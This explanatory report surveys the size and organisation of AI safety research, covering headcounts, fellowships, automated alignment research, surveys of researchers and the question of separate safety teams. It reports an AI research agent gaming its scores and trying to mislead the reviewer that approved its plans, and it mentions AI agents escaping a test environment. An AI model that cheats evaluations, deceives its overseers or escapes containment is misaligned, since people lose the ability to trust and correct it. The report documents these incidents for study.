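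The conference data support the CHAI researcher's objection to McAleese's count. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable full text had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. The search probably missed about a tenth of such connections, but most of the papers would still have none if these were included. Many of the researchers who wrote the unconnected papers may spend most of their time on other subjects, so counting them would add fewer FTEs than people.

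| What counts as safety | What it is compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 85 people in full-time technical safety teams | 11,000 employees of four AI companies | 0.8% |
| 373 people in any safety role | The same employees | 3.4% |
| Articles on safety, security or related concerns | AI articles with Chinese authors, 2019–2024 | 1.5% |
| The same broad definition | All English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | 3% |
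| The same broad definition | AI articles with American authors, 2019–2024 | 4.5% |
| Papers on AI control only | Papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 0.02% |
| Papers on the safety of advanced AI | The same papers | 4.2% |
| Papers on the safety of advanced AI | Papers at two of the conferences in 2026 | 8.3% |

The count of 85 people in the top row comes from McAleese's 2025 figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He does not list xAI. AI control means methods meant to stop a model from doing damage even if it is trying to.

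A count of Anthropic's papers would overstate how much of its work is on safety, because the company generally does not publish its capabilities research.

### Whether people or places are scarce

Many people enter the field through fellowships, which pay them to do research for a few months under an experienced mentor. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) describes a ten-week programme with a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and mentors from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to graduate from technical fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. These figures are rough and rest partly on unpublished research.

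If they are roughly right, a single year's graduates would outnumber McAleese's entire technical field by more than three to one. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety. If 2,000 graduates did equally well, 1,600 would have to find jobs in a field that employed about 600 people a year earlier. So either the field is much larger than McAleese thought, or many graduates will not find safety jobs. Some people may also complete more than one fellowship.

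The number of applications suggests that many people want to work on safety. With a 3% acceptance rate, 2,000 places would attract about 67,000 applications. Even if each person applied to ten programmes, there would be more than 6,000 applicants. Applying is much easier than giving up a career, and nobody knows how many of those rejected would have done useful work. Still, a lack of interest is unlikely to be the reason safety research is small.

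Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so a lack of places is only part of the problem. They may have high standards, or they may miss good candidates because a programme with thousands of applications can spend little time on each. Employers then look for people who can work with little supervision, because there are few senior researchers to supervise them.

MATS now runs three fellowships a year instead of two, which helps more people enter the field but also means more juniors are looking for supervisors. Fewer programmes train security specialists, though nearly half of the AI company vacancies on one job board for the field listed information security skills. A general appeal to take up safety research would therefore mostly add to the juniors who need supervision.

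### When AI systems do the research

A headcount measures effort only if each researcher produces roughly as much as before, and AI systems can now do some safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether Claude could find ways to correct ten known faults in AI models. The faults included deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user at the expense of the truth. The work came out of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

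For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the copy spent about 30 minutes training a small model on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five copies could see the score before trying again. They were not allowed to train on test questions or on answers from a stronger model.

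The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 closes half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

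According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test that Claude had not seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues tried on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, still worked.

They then asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human ideas closed 20%. These averages make the difference look larger than it was, because Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

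The contest also favoured Claude, which could learn from each attempt, while the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI systems look for promising methods, and people refine them.

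Chen and colleagues put the cost of each copy of Claude at about $4 an hour, while they paid a researcher $150 an hour. Five copies working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding chips, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The system could therefore try well over a hundred ideas for about the cost of one from a human researcher.

Claude still depended on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of its proposals built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap Claude closed on sycophancy fell from 29% to 21%, though they ran each version only once. Giving Claude a human researcher's idea to start from made no difference, perhaps because it could already read the literature behind the idea.

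Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a more powerful system. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The corrected version closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the result covers only ten faults and does not show that the two versions were equally safe.

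Claude cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these it resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they warn that a system that tried harder to avoid detection could tamper with the scoring or select only its best runs.

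The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" faults, which is a fairer description. Without an existing test, Claude had nothing to measure its improvements against, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the corrections lasted through extensive further training on other tasks.

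Many important safety questions have no test that a program can score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such questions could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. A company might then release a dangerous model because a large body of convincing but mistaken research had led it to believe the model was safe.

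Automation also speeds up capabilities research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that leading models already contribute to the development of their successors. Suppose a company has 100 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers, and automation makes the first group ten times as productive but the second only three times. The company still has one safety researcher for every ten in capabilities, but it now does only 3% as much safety research as capabilities research. Chen and colleagues worry about this kind of difference because it is easier to measure whether a model has become more capable than whether it will behave well over days of unsupervised work.

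The number of researchers still matters because people need to check what AI systems produce. At half an hour per paper, one person would need about 20 weeks to read all 1,601 of Claude's short papers, and Claude could write more in the meantime. The number of specialists may therefore become a better measure of how much safety research a company can trust than of how much it can do.

### Applying the tests for "too few"

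The counts are most useful for testing whether companies meet a fixed ratio. Suppose only a third of the 11,000 company employees work in research and development. If a third of those worked on safety, as Bengio and colleagues' proposal for budgets might suggest, there would be about 1,220 safety staff, more than three times as many as Glass.ai found. Staff numbers are an imperfect guide to budgets, but the companies would meet the ratio only if Glass.ai had missed most of their safety staff.

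Safety research as a whole is clearly large enough to sustain a community, with 999 papers at two conferences in one year. Control research might not be, with nine papers in eight years. But *How much of ML research is about AI safety* leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, so control researchers may have a healthy community that publishes elsewhere. Its count of three papers on biological risk is also weak evidence of poor coverage, because some of that work is too sensitive to publish.

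Safety papers have multiplied faster than AI papers in general, so safety has kept pace with capabilities by publication count. But that count doesn't measure whether researchers are learning to control new systems as fast as their colleagues build them, and a thousand papers could bring little progress in controlling them.

None of these counts shows how much one more researcher would add, which the test of equal marginal value requires. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests where she might add most. Finding another way to reduce sycophancy now takes little effort, but somebody still has to work out how to test for faults nobody can yet measure.

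## Whether other researchers take responsibility or assume someone else has

A field can neglect safety because most of its members think the work is unimportant, or because they think it is important but expect someone else to do it. Psychologists call the second possibility diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act. Anyone who wants more safety research needs to know which is happening, because more evidence of danger will not change what a researcher does if she already accepts the danger but assumes her colleagues are dealing with it.

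John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated the effect in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students joined an intercom discussion in which all the other voices were recordings, and one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the speaker fell silent, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

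If real groups had behaved this way, with each listener deciding independently, the chance that nobody helped would have been about 15% in all three cases, so the victim would have been hardly any worse off even though each person did less. Help may be even more likely in real emergencies. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten.

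### When one volunteer is enough

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled the problem mathematically in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of N people receives a benefit U if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses K, which is smaller than U. They decide at the same time, without talking. Each person is better off acting only if no one else does. So if they all behave alike, each must act with some probability between zero and one.

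Let q be the chance that a given person does nothing. Acting is worth U − K for certain. Doing nothing is worth U unless the other N − 1 people also do nothing, which has a probability of q^(N−1). People will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same:

U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1))

It follows that q^(N−1) = K/U, and the chance that nobody acts is

q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows what happens when acting costs a tenth of the benefit each person receives.

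| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.3 | Nearly 10% |

A group of 1,000 gets slightly more volunteers on average than a group of two, but is about ten times as likely to get none. Even so, the chance that nobody acts never exceeds K/U, so it stays small when the burden of acting is small relative to the benefit. If many people notice that a model has failed a refusal test, and the burden of reporting it is a hundredth of the benefit to each of them, the chance that nobody reports it is below 1%. If the burden is half the benefit, as it might be for a change of career, the chance that nobody acts approaches 50%.

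The game also has solutions in which one particular person always acts and the others never do, because none of them would gain by behaving differently. A known specialist therefore removes the dilemma, as long as the others are right about who she is and what she is doing.

### Why safety research is a different problem

Safety research needs many contributors, which makes volunteering less attractive. In the earlier example, a field of 1,000 researchers needs 100 people on safety. In the extreme case where 99 would achieve nothing, one more volunteer matters only if exactly 99 others have come forward. If everyone volunteers with the same probability, the chance of this is at most about 4%. Researchers who count only their own benefit would not give up a tenth of it for a 4% chance of obtaining it, so none of them volunteers.

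The field could solve this problem by naming 100 people, each of whom would then know that the project depended on her. It could also solve it if researchers cared about one another, because a 4% chance of helping 1,000 people is worth far more than a tenth of the benefit to one. In practice, 99 safety researchers would achieve nearly as much as 100, so a volunteer can do some good without being decisive.

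Some people also enjoy safety research, and companies pay them for it. They lose little by volunteering, or even gain from it, so they will do the work whatever they expect from others. The thousands of applications to safety fellowships suggest there are many such people. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a poor explanation for a shortage of newcomers. It could better explain why researchers with established careers elsewhere do not check their own methods, or ask whether the safety team has enough staff.

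It also applies only to people who think AI safety work is needed. A researcher who believes that advanced AI is centuries away may be mistaken, but she is not assuming that someone else will do the work.

### What researchers said in interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. Most (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

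Of the 55 researchers whose views on doing alignment research were recorded, 13 were potentially interested. This probably overstates interest among all 97, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments about risk. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive.

Some of those who were not interested said that AI safety was not their problem, since they had other priorities, skills and positions. Others wanted examples of the danger in current systems, or thought they were too far from the forefront of research to be useful. Only some of these answers show diffusion of responsibility. A specialist in medical imaging who says she has the wrong skills, for example, is arguing for a division of labour, and she may be right.

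The clearest sign of diffusion of responsibility was a belief that "other people are on top of this". Many of the researchers (the published summary doesn't give a number) thought that society, leading AI companies or governments already had adequate rules and safety measures, or would have them in time. But they were relying on a small group, since McAleese estimated that technical safety research had only 300 full-time equivalents that year.

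The interviews seem to have changed people's beliefs more than their actions. When Gates contacted the researchers again five to six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. Some may have exaggerated to please their interviewer. Still, 15% is a lot for one conversation, and it suggests that at least a few people had been inactive because nobody had raised the subject with them.

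### How practitioners pass responsibility along

People who build AI systems are in different positions, unlike the bystanders in Diekmann's model. Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia for *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners* (2020). The practitioners accepted some responsibility for what their systems did but saw it as limited. They said that powerful bodies set the terms of their work, users decided what to do with the product, and AI systems could develop in ways their makers did not control.

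This way of dividing responsibility is harder to correct than bystanders' silence because much of it is accurate. A manager who can decide whether to release a system may not understand how it could fail, while an engineer who does may have no power to stop the release. Each can truthfully say that the other has knowledge or authority they lack, and the system may be released without anyone combining the two. Orr and Davis's 21 interviews in one country cannot show how common this is, and the interviewees included people who built applications as well as researchers.

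A much larger survey, of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, found signs of the same habit (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. But when the researchers named their greatest worry, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what other people might do with AI, such as using it for crime or trusting it blindly. O'Donovan and colleagues see "some evidence" of a division of moral labour in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for how it is used.

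These two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the survey question lets respondents decide who the creators of AI systems are. Researchers who prove theorems about learning, or who make training cheaper, may agree that the creators are responsible without counting themselves as creators.

Experts asked to rank the responsible parties also tend to put the companies first. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts answered three rounds of questions about 24 risks in late 2025. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies). According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, responsibility here combined an obligation to take the lead, the skills and resources to address the risk, and a role in causing the harm.

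By that definition, the efficiency researcher's employer is among the most responsible. But companies act through people, and ranking organisations does not show which of their employees has to do anything.

### Support for more safety research since 2016

Most AI researchers who answer surveys want more safety research. Many of the figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace on the future of AI. They appear in its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and its earlier surveys of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The 2019 figure comes from a separate survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

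| Year of survey | Respondents to the survey | Share who wanted safety to have more priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 47–49% (published figures differ) |
| 2019 | 524 | 68% |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | About 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 72% |

DailyAI reported the figure for 2023. AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest figure in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the 72% figure and describes the sample.

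Almost all the growth came between 2016 and 2019, when the definition also changed. The 2016 survey described safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than at improving capabilities. Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at following the operator's intentions. Hardly anyone opposes trustworthy systems, so the wording may explain some of the increase. But AI Impacts later found about the same level of support in its own surveys, which suggests that opinion did change.

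The nearly flat line after 2019 probably understates the growth in support. Each survey asked whether safety should have more priority than it had at the time. Safety research grew considerably between 2019 and 2024, so a person who answered "more" in both years wanted safety to have a higher priority in 2024 than they had wanted in 2019.

Who replied matters more than any of these small changes. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580. People who care about safety may be more willing to answer questions about it. If only half of those who did not reply wanted more safety research, the true figure would be about 52% instead of 72%. AI Impacts also thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it used. These researchers' opinions would matter most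 to the efficiency researcher.

The same survey shows that wanting more safety research is different from wanting slower AI development. Asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. If the same people answered both questions, more than half of those who wanted more safety research did not choose a slower pace. They seem to hope that safety can catch up without slowing anyone else's work.

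### Whether they are worried about catastrophe

Other results make the field look much less concerned. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" When they sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

In the latest AI Impacts survey, by contrast, respondents' average estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was about 18%, and 51% of them put it at 10% or more. The two results are compatible, because a person may think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fake videos, which are already here. Among the AI Impacts respondents, 83% saw false information as a serious concern over the next 30 years, while 46% said the same of powerful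 AI with badly chosen goals.

The 3.4% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues drew their categories. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), very advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories. That is still a minority, but under the broad definition of safety, most of the other worries on the list also count, including misuse, bias and invasion of privacy.

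O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction, because this treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by pointing out that four differently worded questions produced similar answers. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on one odd phrase, but it doesn't show that researchers know how to estimate such a probability. AI Impacts also urges caution about the numbers.

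Their own survey has weaknesses as well. They invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% of those invited finished it. About 77% of the people whose answers they analysed worked in universities or research organisations, and all of them answered before the most recent generations of AI systems existed.

The range of answers still suggests that researchers may have different tasks in mind when they call for more safety work. Someone worried about losing control of AI may see a company's large team for preventing misuse and wrongly conclude that the company has his concern covered too.

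### Whether researchers know enough to judge

A researcher who leaves safety to others needs some idea of what those others are doing. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how familiar AI experts were with AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 replied. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

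In this group, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements about risk. A person can consistently think that a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to keep it in mind. But the overlap shows that agreeing researchers should be "concerned" implies little commitment, since the word could mean anything from reading an article to changing jobs.

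Field then asked about particular ideas. A third of the experts had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

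These figures are less striking given how little the same experts knew about some ordinary machine learning terms. More than 40% knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard statistical tool, or empirical risk minimisation, a basic principle of how machines learn from data. Researchers often know little of the vocabulary outside their own specialty. People can also understand a danger without knowing what safety researchers call it.

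Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and suggests that better communication should start with those concepts. But people who doubt the danger have little reason to read about it, so their doubts could have caused their unfamiliarity. Either way, a person who has barely heard of the alignment problem can hardly know whether her colleagues are close to solving it, so when she says the safety team is handling the problem, she is relying on the team's reputation.

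### Wanting the work and doing it

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey offers the most direct comparison between supporting safety research and doing it. In the survey, 68% of respondents wanted safety to have more priority, while 15% said they were "very familiar" with it, an answer that meant they had worked on the topic. Supporters outnumbered people with experience by more than four to one, even though the survey defined safety broadly.

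Researchers who support safety research may not do it themselves because they are better at something else or expect less credit for it, so the gap between support and participation is not evidence of hypocrisy. But the survey questions are about what society or the field should do, and a respondent can answer "more" without deciding who will do the work.

A more useful survey would ask supporters what they have done short of changing topic, such as testing their own models for new risks in the past year, arguing for a safety post when their department was hiring, or sending back a paper that ignored an obvious danger. If most of the 72% had done none of these, diffusion of responsibility would explain the field's behaviour much better than it does now.

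Zhang and colleagues asked what people would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Among all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Most had never faced this situation, so their answers are predictions, but they suggest that researchers find it easier to accept a personal duty when the project is specific and their own employer is responsible for it.

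### NeurIPS's impact statements

In 2020, NeurIPS tried to give every author a small part of the job by requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad. Authors could write that theoretical work had no foreseeable consequences. The idea already had support, as 59% of researchers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues the year before had agreed that institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of research before publishing it.

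The requirement addressed one cause of diffusion of responsibility, because nobody could assume that someone else would write their statement. It did much less to ensure that the statements were good. Reviewers checked whether authors had addressed the subject, but the conference told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. A separate ethics review had more effect. NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions and, according to Zhang and colleagues, rejected four on ethical grounds after ethics advisers had looked at them.

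*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample of the statements and found that they varied widely in how specific they were, how certain they sounded and whether they discussed harms as well as benefits. Their subjects included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion.

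Both studies examined only what authors wrote, so they cannot show whether writing the statement changed anyone's research. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because authors usually write it after the experiments are finished and close to the deadline, when they have a strong incentive to describe the project as harmless. Writing it could still affect their next project, but someone would have to follow authors for several years to find out.

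In 2021, NeurIPS made the separate impact statement optional and added ethics guidelines and a checklist that included a question about whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu et al., 2022) analysed 231 statements from that year. Authors differed in whether they wrote as if they could do something about a harm themselves, and in whom they made responsible for preventing it, so even someone writing about their own paper could leave the problem to others.

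A checklist takes less time than a written statement and makes it harder to forget a question, but an author can tick a box without thinking. Statements can become just as mechanical. ICML later required impact statements and supplied a standard text for papers that needed no special discussion, which the efficiency researcher could copy into her paper in a few seconds. The text says that the work may have many consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

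She would learn more if the conference required her to test something. If it asked whether her cheaper training method had changed how often a model refused dangerous requests, she would have to run the experiment, and a reviewer could check whether she had. That question would not suit most papers, so a conference that wanted useful answers would need different questions for different kinds of research, and people with the expertise to write them.

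### The employees' letter of July 2026

Unlike NeurIPS authors, who were required to take part, AI company employees organised voluntarily around a more ambitious request. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the speed of AI development. Many probably worked outside the safety teams. Even if all 373 safety staff whom Glass.ai counted at four companies had signed, they would make up only about a third of the signatories. The comparison is rough because that count may be too low and some signatories may work at other companies.

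Each additional signature on a petition makes the next one safer, because a company can punish one critic more easily than 1,000. This differs from Diekmann's model of the volunteer's dilemma, where each additional volunteer makes the next one less necessary. An engineer who thought she was alone in worrying can also see from the names that people on her own corridor agree with her.

An earlier petition shows that such pressure can work. In 2018, some 3,000 Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, a contract to analyse images for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew it. The employees wanted one company to give up one project, and anyone could see whether it had. But the speed of AI development depends on several companies, each of which can say that slowing down alone would achieve nothing.

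The companies' leaders moved closer to the letter's position. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The letter may have contributed, but another strong reason was that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment in July and attacked the company Hugging Face.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September after three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought the two companies had different problems. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, better information might help at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic. This is the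 opinion of one former employee who had just left in protest.

Others stay because they think they can do more good inside. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and safety staff are overrepresented, so the interviews are a poor guide to what most employees think.

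A safety researcher can give Nanda's reason, but the efficiency researcher would need a different one. If she signed the letter and went back to making training cheaper, she would be supporting a slower pace while helping her company move faster. She might defend this by arguing that only an agreement between companies can work, and that if she stopped alone she would lose her career and change nothing. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rejects the same defence when companies use it. According to SMARTmania, he thinks that they exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own.

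## Whether safety can be separated from the rest of the work

A researcher who works on efficiency can leave safety to specialists only if they can do the safety work without her. They can run a refusal test on a finished model, but they can't undo the shortcuts she took while training it, and they may not know she took any. In AI companies, this mostly comes up as the question of whether safety researchers should have their own team or work alongside the people who build the models.

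### The case for a separate team

A separate team can concentrate on safety. A safety researcher who sits with product engineers will often end up helping them meet a deadline, because safety results, unlike products, usually have no launch date. Small groups that are free to concentrate can achieve a lot. In the Bloomberg column that Mint republished, Parmy Olson points out that about a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of its Nobel-winning work on proteins.

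A team with its own budget can also continue work that won't produce results for years. If it has to ask for money or computing power each quarter, it competes with projects that will bring in customers sooner.

The strongest reason to separate safety from the rest of the work is to keep the people who check a system independent of those who build it. Suppose engineers overlook 10% of the dangerous faults in a system, and a second group then examines it and also overlooks 10%. If the groups make their mistakes independently, only 1% of the faults get past both. But if the second group relies on the engineers' data and reasoning, it may overlook exactly the same faults, and 10% still get through. A checker whose job depends on the engineers' manager may also find it hard to report the faults she does notice.

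### The case for integration

Long before a safety team sees a system, engineers have made many of the choices that determine how safe it is. For an AI model, these include the text it learns from, the behaviour its training rewards and the tools it can use. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* mentions an experiment that showed one way flawed training incentives can make a model misbehave more broadly. The people who set those incentives are doing safety work, whether or not it is in their job descriptions.

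A safety team that receives a finished model has fewer options than one involved during development. It can add a filter, train the model to refuse certain requests, or advise against releasing it. Filters and refusal training may leave the underlying problem in place, as jailbreaks show. Advice against release is hardest for the company to accept at that stage, because it has already spent the money to build the model and may have announced a release date.

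According to this argument, people with safety skills need to be present when their colleagues make the important choices, and to have some influence over those choices, but not everybody needs to become a safety researcher.

### What went wrong with Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

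NASA had safety staff, but the shuttle programme largely paid for them by "buying" safety services from NASA's centres. The safety experts therefore depended for their livelihoods on the programme they were supposed to check. One official in Houston represented his centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters, so he had to independently assess his own activities. Safety staff took part in the groups that dealt with the foam strike, but were largely silent. Managers refused engineers' requests for pictures of the damage, and the engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed.

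NASA had heard this criticism before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office. NASA set one up at headquarters, but its head had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency, and the programmes still funded much of that work. Congress's auditors objected to the funding in 1990, and the Board found the same problem in 2003.

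It recommended a technical authority that would set the engineering standards, have the sole power to waive them, and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

The Board also found that safety engineering was too far removed from ordinary engineering to have much effect on the shuttle's design. One of its models was Naval Reactors, the organisation in charge of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, which had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. There, the engineers who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, instead of leaving it to a separate oversight office. But they don't answer to the managers responsible for costs and deadlines. So the Board wanted safety staff to be independent of the programme's budget and schedule but close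 to its engineering. People who argue about separate safety teams in AI often treat independence from budget and schedule as the same thing as separation from engineering.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the findings about NASA itself, because the Board picked organisations that had good records. The Board reports, for example, that 2.9% of launches failed when the independent Aerospace Corporation had checked the rocket for the US Air Force, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The checks may explain much of that difference, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

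Independent checkers are also of little use if they are bad at their job. A few months before the Columbia accident, NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same part of the shuttle's fuel tank again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later calculated that foam had come off there on about 10% of missions.

An earlier foam problem shows the weakness of late fixes. NASA had changed the gas it used to make some of the foam, to release fewer chemicals that damage the ozone layer. On a flight in 1997, foam began to come off earlier than usual, and inspectors counted 308 marks on the shuttle. Engineers spent the next nine missions thinning the foam and drilling vent holes in it, then closed the matter even though they had only reduced the shedding to its old level. A different part of the foam later hit Columbia, but the danger was of the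 same kind, and by then NASA had got used to it.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a separate team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute over four years for work on this problem.

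The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining 25 or so members. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reports that the company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it as a standalone team. OpenAI said this change had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

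Leike gave a different account, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI, responded by describing an approach that included "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They favoured testing models under development over theorising about future ones. This is a serious argument for integration, because researchers can only run experiments on models that exist.

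The main dispute was over compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20% and that senior managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One said nobody had defined the promise. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could not yet have broken its promise when it dissolved the team. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute.

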